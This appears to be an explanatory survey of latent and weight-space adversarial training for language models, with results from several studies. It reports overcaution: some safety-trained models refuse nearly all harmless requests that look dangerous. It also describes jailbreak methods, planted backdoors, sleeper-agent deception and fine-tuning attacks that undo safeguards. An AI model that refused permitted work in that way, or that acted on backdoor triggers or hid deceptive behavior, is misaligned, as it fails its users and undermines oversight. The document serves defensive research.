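# Generalized adversarial training: making language models robust to changes in their embeddings, activations and weights

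## What is generalized adversarial training, and why does Casper think it is needed?

Generalized adversarial training is a method for making AI models safer by training them against an adversary that can alter their internals as well as their inputs. The adversary is an optimization procedure. It searches for a small change, either to the numbers the model computes as it processes an input or to the learned numbers that define the model, that causes misbehavior. Training then adjusts the model until it behaves well despite the change. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Typical failures are helping with a dangerous request, or turning harmful when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, introduced the name in a 2024 talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, where he also proposed using the same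 internal attacks to measure how fragile a model is.

### Adversarial training, outside and inside the model

Ordinary adversarial training works on inputs. Take an image classifier M with weights θ, an image x and its correct label y. An inner search looks for the disturbance δ, no larger than a chosen bound ε, that raises the classifier's error L the most. An outer step then changes the weights to lower the error on the disturbed image. Over a whole training set, the objective is

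$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(M_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Without the bound, the adversary could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and "cat" would no longer be the right answer.

Text is harder to disturb because you can't add a tiny amount to a word. Language model developers mostly rely on red teams, which are people or programs that search for prompts that cause failures. The developers then train the model to respond properly to those prompts.

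An adversary with access to the inside of the model has more ways to attack it. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The adversary can shift an embedding slightly, producing a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

Each layer of the network then computes new vectors from those of the layer before. Researchers call these intermediate vectors latents, or hidden activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues treat the embedding as the first latent and describe deeper latents as holding concepts in a more compressed and abstract form (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, 2024). A single change to the latents in a middle layer may therefore have an effect that would otherwise require a very unusual prompt. Training a model to withstand such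 changes is called latent adversarial training, or LAT.

A disturbance to the latents lasts for one run of the model, whereas changing the weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed during a run, produces a new model. The usual attack on weights is few-shot fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples that brings back behavior earlier training had suppressed. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten examples could be enough to undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, as Che, Casper and colleagues recount in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025).

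### Casper's argument

Casper starts from the observation that language models often stay good at things their developers tried very hard to make them bad at. One of his examples was Cygnet, a model he called state of the art and very robust, which Gray Swan AI had released about a week before he spoke. Within about a day of the release, red teamers had found simple prompting strategies that got it to give instructions for an incendiary weapon.

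Part of the problem is that there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different strings of twenty tokens, while common estimates put the number of particles in the observable universe near 10^80. Red teams therefore search with heuristics and miss some failures. Casper wants both to shrink the gap between the failures that developers find and the ones that exist, and to estimate its size. Trying more prompts helps shrink the gap but does little to estimate it because, as Che and colleagues explain, the worst behavior found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst behavior the model can produce.

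The gap is more worrying because fixing known failures often does not fix related unknown ones. Casper and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues (2022), whose adversarially trained text classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable to the same attack method used in their training.

A possible explanation is how fine-tuning changes a model. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that refuses certain requests. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether it changes a model's abilities or only how the model uses them. They used models simple enough to examine in detail. In one experiment, they built a small network that counted how often a certain character occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different character. They constructed some of the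 fine-tuning data so that the two counts always differed by the same number, q. A network could get all of these examples right by counting the original character and adding q, but this method would fail on strings where the counts differed by another amount.

In their experiments, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. It typically added a thin transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons often brought back the old behavior, and a simple linear readout of the inner layers could still recover the old answers. When a model seemed to have lost an ability, a few steps of further training on part of the original data restored it.

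It is less certain how far this applies to commercial chatbots. Most of the experiments used synthetic tasks, with a check on language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues also use the word "wrapper" only for cases where the old ability fits the fine-tuning data but not the wider task, and they designed their data to encourage this. That refusal training on a large model is such a case is an inference, but a fairly good one, because ten examples are far too few to teach a model a broad ability it lacks. When ten examples restore an ability, the model probably had it all along. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also concludes, from a wider body of research, that fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them.

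If the model still has the ability, there may be a way to elicit it that no red team has tried. For example, a backdoor is a behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has almost no chance of guessing it. But the network has to detect the trigger somewhere between input and output. An adversary with access to the latents can push the network into the state that the trigger would produce, without ever finding the trigger itself. Training can then break the link between that state and the harmful behavior. Casper and colleagues hypothesize that failures that are hard to elicit through inputs may be comparatively easy to elicit through latents.

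The last step in Casper's argument comes from safety engineering, where engineers design structures to withstand more stress than they expect in use. His example is a building with a safety factor of five, which can bear five times its maximum intended load. He wants developers to apply the same principle to language models by training and testing them under small changes to their activations and weights. A model that behaves well despite such tampering should also behave well when a user can only control its text input.

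The analogy is imperfect. A floor that holds five times the usual load will also hold the usual load, because the stress is of the same kind. Changing a model's latents is a different kind of stress from giving it a strange prompt. An adversary with no limits could reproduce the latents that any prompt would cause, but it would always win, and the model would learn nothing. Bounding the changes makes training possible but leaves out any prompt whose latents lie beyond the bound. Experiments are needed to show how much of the safety margin remains.

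The premises are also in tension, because LAT, as Casper and his collaborators practice it, is itself a form of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mostly adds wrappers, LAT might just add a thicker one and leave the underlying ability intact. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that training on disturbed latents should do more to remove the circuitry behind the unwanted behavior, because latents represent features more abstractly than inputs do. Jain and colleagues' wrapper finding does not settle this, since they studied ordinary fine-tuning.

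### Closed models and public weights

Casper's case combines two reasons for attacking a model's internals, and one can accept either without the other.

Tampering is a threat in its own right because some attackers can change a model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, a thief may leak a closed one, and some companies let customers fine-tune their models through an online service. If an evaluator can restore a suppressed ability in such a model with a short fine-tuning run, an attacker can too. Developers have nevertheless skipped such tests. Che and colleagues note that Meta reported no tampering attacks in its red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose weights it then released.

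Casper's engineering principle is hard to meet in this setting, because someone who has the weights can train the model for as long as their budget allows, on as many examples as they can collect. A test with a hundred examples and a few training steps puts less stress on the model than it may face in use, so passing it does not show that the model has any safety margin.

Outsiders can only send text to a closed model, so they cannot alter its latents. For such a model, internal attacks are useful only as a stand-in for harmful inputs that nobody has thought of yet. Casper and colleagues ran their LAT experiments for this purpose, and they write that the threat they consider is not an attacker with access to the latent space. Their final goal was for models to hold up under differences between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand, such as backdoors, new kinds of attack,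 and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

A successful internal attack shows much less about a closed model. Real inputs cannot produce every possible latent state, so an adversary may push the network into a state that no prompt would cause, and the resulting failure may never occur in use. Casper and colleagues see an advantage in giving the adversary this freedom, because it may reach failures that developers' own searches missed. But using internal attacks as a stand-in for unforeseen input attacks requires evidence that models that withstand internal attacks also withstand unfamiliar inputs. Truly unforeseen attacks cannot be studied in advance, so Che and colleagues instead use input attacks that played no part in training the models.

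### Where the idea came from

Most of this reasoning is older than Casper's name for it. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, listed ways to make an adversary's job easier, including letting it control part of a model's internal computation. He added that the adversary would need constraints, because one with too much power could cause a failure trivially.

Paul Christiano's essay "Worst-case guarantees" (2019) describes a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody had managed to factor. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write down the input that triggers the bad behavior. But somebody may publish the factors after the model is deployed, and the model could then misbehave. Later writers kept returning to this example, including a commenter who quotes it under the blog post *some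 thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*.

Christiano's remedy was to relax the task so that the adversary only has to describe a dangerous situation, not produce it. He called these descriptions pseudo-inputs and set two conditions for them. If the model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary should find it easily, and it should still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them. "An input that contains X" is a fair pseudo-input, but "whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could pass. Evan Hubinger worked out the details the same year in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where he suggested weighting each pseudo-input by how likely it is to come up in deployment, so that absurd ones would count for little. The bound ε in LAT is a crude replacement for that weighting, because it limits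 the size of a disturbance regardless of whether any real input would cause it.

Computer vision researchers turned to latents for a different reason. According to Casper and colleagues, perturbing latents during training was a computationally efficient way to make image classifiers resist small changes to pixels, with little loss of accuracy on normal images. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2018) did this to the hidden layers of classifiers at the scale of ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled photographs.

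Adam Jermyn proposed a concrete version of the relaxed adversary in a 2022 post, *Latent Adversarial Training*. He was worried about deception, where a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is in training but would behave badly once deployed. In his setup, an Agent processes an input, and a Surgeon inspects the resulting activations and modifies them to make the Agent do as badly as possible. Training then updates the Agent to cope with these changes. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon can find and change the activations that the factors would change, without having to factor the number.

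Jermyn saw that an unrestricted Surgeon would win too easily, because it could force the model to output any word by making large changes to the final layer's activations. He proposed barring it from the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. He also wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure that humans could understand, because he feared a complex one might develop its own aims.

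One reader of the post observed that if the switch is a single activation that takes a very large value, a cap on each change would prevent the Surgeon from flipping it directly. The Surgeon would then have to nudge many earlier activations together, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large ones or many small ones. Another reader asked why training would not push the Agent to scramble its internals until the Surgeon could no longer find the switch. A stronger version of this objection, in the discussion under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, is that a model could implement its bad rule in an arbitrarily obfuscated way, and it might then take arbitrarily large changes to make the model act as if it had seen the factors.

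Jermyn thought that LAT could not fix a model that was already robustly deceptive, and that developers would have to apply it from the start of training. In their 2024 experiments, Casper and colleagues instead planted backdoors in pretrained models and then used LAT to remove them. A planted backdoor resembles deception in that the bad behavior waits for a cue, but nothing in the model actively hides it. Success in these experiments is encouraging evidence that LAT can help with hidden triggers, but it doesn't show whether LAT could keep deception from forming.

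Casper's terminology has changed over time. In his July 2024 talk, whose published transcript is dated October, he also used the phrase "model manipulation attacks". In a blog post on 30 July he wrote of generalized adversarial "testing". By 2025 he, Che and colleagues had settled on "model tampering attacks" for the same class of attacks. The training half was published mostly as latent adversarial training (LAT). The early 2024 version was untargeted, meaning that the adversary pushes the model away from the right answer. In July 2024 Sheshadri and colleagues followed with a targeted version, in which the adversary pushes the model toward a chosen bad answer.

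## How does training against altered activations work, and what has it achieved?

Any layer divides a network into two parts: f, which turns an input x into latents, and g, which turns those latents into an output. Ordinary adversarial training disturbs what goes into f, so the model computes g(f(x + δ)). Untargeted LAT keeps the same objective but disturbs what comes out of f:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

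In targeted LAT, the search instead finds the disturbance that makes a chosen bad answer ỹ most likely, such as compliance with a dangerous request. Training then makes the right answer y likely in spite of it:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big),\qquad \min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\,y_i\big)$$

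### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps.

1. Run a prompt through f to get its latents.
2. Search for a damaging disturbance by projected gradient descent. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change helps the adversary most. The search takes a step that way, shrinks the disturbance back to length ε if it has grown too long, and repeats.
3. Hold the disturbance fixed and update the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite it.
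4. Update the weights on harmless requests with no disturbance, so that the model stays useful.

Sheshadri and colleagues disturb the residual stream, the running vector for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. Disturbing it at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ε, worked better than disturbing it at one. For the fourth step, they either trained the model on good answers to harmless requests or penalized differences from the original model's predictions. The penalty generally worked better.

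Casper and colleagues also keep each altered activation within the range that activations in the same batch cover, which makes the search less likely to end up in an irrelevant part of the latent space.

A small example shows what an adversary gains from access to the latents. Suppose an input x = 1 produces the latents (x, 0.5), and the rest of the network computes a refusal score of 2a + b from latents (a, b). The score starts at 2.5. An adversary that can change the input by 0.5 can lower x to 0.5, which reduces the score to 1.5. An adversary that can move the latents by a distance of 0.5 lowers the score most by moving them opposite to (2, 1), the direction in which the score rises fastest. The score then falls by 0.5√5, to about 1.38. The latents are now roughly (0.55, 0.28), which no input can produce because the second latent is 0.5 for every x.

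If the model refuses whenever the score is above 1.4, only the latent adversary succeeds. An adversary that could change only the input would have to change x by 0.56 to lower the score to 1.38, so a model that withstands the latent attack also withstands input changes slightly larger than 0.5. But this margin depends on the scale of the latents. If the first latent were 3x, an input change of 0.5 would move the latents by 1.5, and a latent adversary limited to 0.5 would be weaker than the input adversary. The size of ε therefore means little by itself, and researchers choose it by trial and error.

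### Disturbing the embeddings

When f is only the table that looks up a vector for each token, LAT becomes embedding-space adversarial training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) developed this case in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* to reduce the compute that adversarial training needs. The main earlier method, R2D2, searches for strings of real tokens that cause harmful answers, and each search takes more than 2,500 runs of the model. In embedding space, ten steps are enough because the search can follow a gradient directly. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2's whole training run takes at least 299 times as much compute as theirs.

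CAT trains a model on harmful requests with disturbed embeddings and on ordinary conversations. A variant, CAPO, omits the conversations and instead keeps the model close to its original version. Both methods were tested on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using attacks written as real text rather than disturbed embeddings.

Much of the robustness carried over. In one attack, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target model complies. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a CAT-trained Zephyr-7B, compared with 40% against the R2D2 version, but it still succeeded often against two other CAT models. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without the disturbances did not make it more robust, which is good evidence that the disturbances caused the improvement.

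Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, a gradient-guided search for harmful token strings. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce at that correlation, so the evidence is weaker than the 0.99 suggests.

They also found that their models tended to refuse commands and answer politely worded questions, whether or not the request was harmful. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were phrased as commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse based on phrasing. Disturbing the embeddings does not make up for training requests that are too uniform. *MixAT* (2025) adds variety by mixing in some attacks made of real tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its running time as comparable to CAT's.

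### Untargeted LAT on images and text

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on failures that were absent from the training. They planted backdoors in each model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it on clean data with adversarial changes to the input (or, for text, the embeddings), with LAT, or with random changes to the latents. They varied ε, plotted normal performance against robustness, and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

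The largest gains were on images, with the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50. LAT improved the area by 68% more than input training did on 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by something that occurred naturally in the photograph. The natural triggers are probably closer to the failures a developer would miss. The first figure also makes LAT look somewhat better than it is, because input training usually left the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than it had been before.

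The gains from latent adversarial training (LAT) shrank to about 1% on text classification. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model, to recognize descriptions of people being injured. LAT beat embedding-space training by 1.1% on human-written attacks and 1.0% on backdoors. Embedding-space training is LAT applied at the first layer, so perturbing deeper layers seems to have added little here.

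Researchers planted eight backdoors in the chatbot Llama-2-7B, each a keyword that triggered a memorized nonsense sentence. In tests on two datasets with the same eight backdoors, latent adversarial training (LAT) removed the backdoors better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on the other.

Some of the runs on Llama-2 strengthened a backdoor, making the model more likely to produce the planted sentence than before training. This happened with embedding-space training, LAT and random disturbances, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Casper and colleagues could detect it because they knew the trigger keywords. A developer who didn't know them could not tell whether a run was removing a backdoor or strengthening it.

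The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Casper and colleagues tried LAT at several layers and kept the one that gave the best clean and robust performance. A developer can't choose a layer this way for an unknown attack, because they can't measure the model's robustness to it.

### Targeted LAT against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Their full method also included embedding-space training. They tested it with direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Besides PAIR and GCG, these were AutoPrompt (another gradient-guided token search), prefilling (where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer), and many-shot prompts (which contain many examples of compliance) combined with GCG. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

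| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, attack success | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

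The full method resisted every jailbreak better than refusal training did, but lowered the model's general knowledge score by about two and a half points. The jailbreaks' absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader, a language model. With a different grader, PAIR's measured success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54%, though the ranking of the training methods was similar.

On Llama-2-7B, the full method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. It needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

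It is less clear how much of this comes from perturbing the deeper latents. Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding-space training without LAT only on Llama-2, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and prefilling's from 27.7% to 4.3%, so LAT could lower either rate by only a few more points. Most of the reduction in compute relative to R2D2 comes from replacing the token search, which embedding-space training also does.

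On Llama-3, untargeted LAT, which doesn't aim the adversary at a particular bad answer, reduced general performance less than targeted LAT did. It was nearly as good against most attacks but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

### Has LAT solved the sleeper agent problem?

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is a solution to this problem.

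Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models that Rando and colleagues (2024) had given backdoors. Each model would help with harmful requests if a certain keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the models to prefer harmless answers, both with and without LAT. Neither kind of training used the keywords. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one backdoor, the score with the keyword present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and +2.7 after fine-tuning with LAT. LAT helped in all five cases, whereas ordinary fine-tuning did little and entrenched one of the backdoors.

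The removal was incomplete, however. In the weakest case, the model's answers after LAT scored about 0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it.

These backdoors were also easier targets than a sleeper agent's would be. Their triggers were fixed keywords, which *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes as an early type. Newer triggers can depend on context, sentence structure or style. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew roughly what the hidden behavior was, so they could use the adversary to elicit harmful answers.

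The form of a backdoor's trigger may matter little. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors with keyword, style and syntax triggers, all of which made the model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, different kinds of trigger often shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 means the same direction). A disturbance that produces harmful answers could therefore stand in for many triggers. Iwahana and colleagues caution that the similarity may partly reflect the similar answers the triggers produce. Still, they found that planting a backdoor of their own and training it away also weakened the unknown backdoor already in the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise finds that removing one backdoor can weaken others that shift the activations similarly.

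Backdoors are harder to remove when the defender doesn't know what behavior they trigger. Iwahana and colleagues also assume that the defender knows this behavior, and they say that removing unknown backdoors remains challenging. Someone worried about a sleeper agent may not know whether to look for harmful answers, sabotaged code or something else. Untargeted LAT does not need this knowledge, but it gave mixed results on Llama-2.

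Sheshadri and colleagues therefore claim more than their results support. The results show that a developer who can describe the bad behavior can use targeted LAT to remove much of a keyword backdoor without knowing the keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the method on Hubinger and colleagues' models.

They found LAT hard to tune, and its results depended on the dataset, the layers and ε. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They did not examine the mechanisms, so they say the results "support but do not yet confirm" their hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behavior.

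### Independent tests in 2026

By 2026 other researchers were using LAT as a standard baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared LAT with their own defense on four models and twelve jailbreaks. Their safety score measures resistance to the jailbreaks, and their utility score averages general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

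| Model | Safety before and after LAT | Utility before and after LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 74.2 → 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 84.4 → 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.2 → 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 83.1 |

LAT made every model much safer, but it damaged some far more than others. Llama-3.1's instruction-following score fell from 84.5 to 17.4, so most of its near-perfect safety has little practical value. Assogba and colleagues describe a single set of LAT settings for all four models, and better tuning might have avoided some of the damage. The results fit Sheshadri and colleagues' warning that LAT is hard to configure.

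Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, found a similar collapse in a LAT version of Llama-2. Almost no attacks succeeded, but the model's score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and its first-turn score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 0.69 to 0.24. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a much smaller drop, from 0.63 to 0.59, on a single-turn version of MT-Bench. The difference between the two drops is too large to be noise. Different system prompts or chat formats might explain it, since Xhonneux and colleagues had shown that a model can seem useful when tested without its chat format but refuse most requests when tested with it.

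LAT models also refuse too many harmless requests that look dangerous. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) found that the original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of the requests in a benchmark of this kind, while the LAT version refused 99%. Sheshadri and colleagues' near-perfect compliance rates came from a different set of harmless requests, which GPT-4 wrote to resemble the harmful ones in style.

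### Newer versions

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search for disturbances takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. To reduce this, the researchers run the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed, then apply the disturbance to the full model. Combined with a method that trains far fewer parameters, this cuts the computation per training step by 29.6% but moderately reduces robustness. They tested it only on language models used as classifiers.

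Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that the adversary in targeted LAT is too narrow. It usually pushes the model toward one fixed harmful answer, whereas real jailbreaks lead to role-play, code, answers in other languages and much else. Their adversary instead searches for several disturbances at an early layer without a target answer, and scores them by how strongly and how differently they shift the latents at a later layer.

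The score is the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are the average shifts. For two shifts of length 1, the norm is √2 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles, so the search favors disturbances with distinct effects. The model then learns to refuse under all of them. Chen and colleagues report that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave more varied harmful answers during the search and resisted jailbreaks better afterward.

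Merzouk and colleagues use no harmful requests in training. They instead apply latent adversarial training (LAT) to 66 statements from personality questionnaires. The model must disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while an adversary alters its activations to make it agree. Standard LAT uses 4,947 harmful prompts, plus about 165,000 harmless ones to preserve usefulness. On Qwen3-8B, the personality method reduced the success rates of direct harmful requests and five jailbreaks to near zero, with little loss on standard benchmarks. On Llama-3-8B, standard LAT was slightly better against some attacks.

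After training with the new method, Qwen3-8B refused 66% of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests, compared with 99% after LAT. This advantage may not be general, because Le and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the method on Llama-3 and found a refusal rate of 97.3%, compared with 99.6% for LAT.

It is also unclear why the personality statements work. Merzouk and colleagues tried reversing the correct answers, shuffling them at random, and using statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. All three could eventually reach low attack success too, but only with severe damage to the model's general ability. Enough disruption will stop a model from giving harmful answers, whatever it has learned about harm, so a low attack success rate is informative only alongside a good measure of the model's remaining abilities.

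## Can a model be trained to withstand changes to its weights?

LAT prepares a model for changes to its latents, but someone who downloads the model can also change its weights. To defend against that with adversarial training, developers have to find damaging weight changes during training and make the model behave well despite them.

### The worst nearby weights

The simplest approach treats the weights as LAT treats the latents, and looks for the most damaging small disturbance. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives the objective for image classifiers. The adversary disturbs each image, as in ordinary adversarial training, and also adds a disturbance v to the weights:

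$$\min_{\theta}\max_{v}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(M_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for each layer } l$$

Each image has its own change δ, but a single change v to the weights has to raise the error on the whole batch. In each layer, the size of v is limited to a fraction γ of the size of the layer's weights, because the absolute size of weights means little. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Training computes the gradient at the changed weights, then removes v and applies the gradient to the original weights.

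This method disturbs a classifier's weights during training to make it more robust to altered images, not to tampering with its weights. Adversarially trained classifiers often withstand attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. One withstood attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images. The method narrows that gap.

The adversary above moves the weights a short distance, by default in one step, to make the classifier worse at its task. A fine-tuning attack on a chatbot instead tries to make the model better at a task its developer wants to block. It may take hundreds of steps, and no bound γ limits how far it can move the weights.

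### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the fine-tuning attack itself into the objective. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

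Here attack(θ) is the weights that a fine-tuning attack would produce starting from θ. The first loss is low if the model is still safe at those weights. The second is low if the model still does well on harmless text before any attack. The two λs set the relative importance of the losses.

Tamirisa and colleagues first give the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. Each round of TAR then has three steps.

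1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the way, measure how safe the copy still is and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
3. Apply these gradients to the original weights, together with a gradient that preserves performance on harmless text.

The third step is an approximation because TAR treats the attack as if it added a fixed amount to the weights. Changing the starting weights would also change the path of the attack, but tracing that effect back through 64 steps is impractical for a large model.

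TAR takes much more computation than LAT. The adversary in LAT needs only a few steps to find a disturbance for a prompt, and the weights stay fixed while it searches. TAR needs a whole fine-tuning run for each update, so its 750 updates required 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, which Tamirisa and colleagues ran on eight large GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters. They saved some computation by treating each point in a run as the end of a shorter attack. Longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting protection, so extending the protection requires more steps.

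The defender also needs a region where the attacker's loss is both high and nearly flat, so that the gradient is small. Starting the attacker further from the goal isn't enough. Suppose the model has one weight θ, the attacker's loss is ½(θ − 3)², and each step moves θ a tenth of the way toward 3. Starting ten times as far away adds only 22 steps, because 0.9²² is about 0.1.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained the model to raise the attacker's loss. The loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but was low afterward. When they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the attack.

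WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous expertise, and random guessing scores 25%. TAR reduced Llama-3-8B's score on the biology questions from 70.5% to 28.1%. The score rose to an average of only 35.2% under 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, while that of a model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, rose from 31.2% to 64.9%.

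This protection reduced the model's general ability, lowering its score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR was also less effective for refusals than for knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

Protection also depended on which attacks the training had simulated. One two-stage attack brought the biology score back to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to the training, the score after the full attack fell to 29.7%. That is a large improvement, but developers have to think of an attack before they can train against it, which is the problem Casper wanted to avoid.

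Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, caution against relying on such defenses. They found that TAR's resistance to a 1,000-step attack varied with the random order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software bug that had limited their original test attacks to orders also used in training. With the bug fixed, the protection was consistent for 500 steps against nearly all attacks but variable after that.

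An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models with safeguards of this kind using well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning, and success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These safeguards are designed for an attacker who has to train harmful knowledge into the model, but a pretrained model already contains a good deal of it, and the attacker may only have to extract it.

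### Does LAT slow relearning?

LAT doesn't simulate changes to the weights, but it could indirectly help a model withstand them. If LAT removes the circuitry behind a behavior, as Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize, fine-tuning should have less to bring back. They tested this by adding LAT to unlearning.

One method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text produces activations close to a random vector while other text produces its usual activations. With LAT, an adversary perturbs the activations to restore the dangerous knowledge, and the model is trained to unlearn it despite the perturbation. The other method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict dangerous text badly.

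Sheshadri and colleagues then retrained each model on just two examples, up to 20 times. Without LAT, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 59.9% with LAT. The uncertainty is considerable, since they made only three runs per method. For example, under RMU the biology score after retraining was 50% without LAT and 43% with it, with standard errors of 6 and 7 points. Still, the score after retraining was lower with LAT for both methods and in both subjects, biology and cybersecurity.

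LAT also helped a model forget the Harry Potter books. The forgetting held up better when researchers asked questions in Spanish, used jailbreak prompts or put summaries of the books in the prompt, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 1.7 points.

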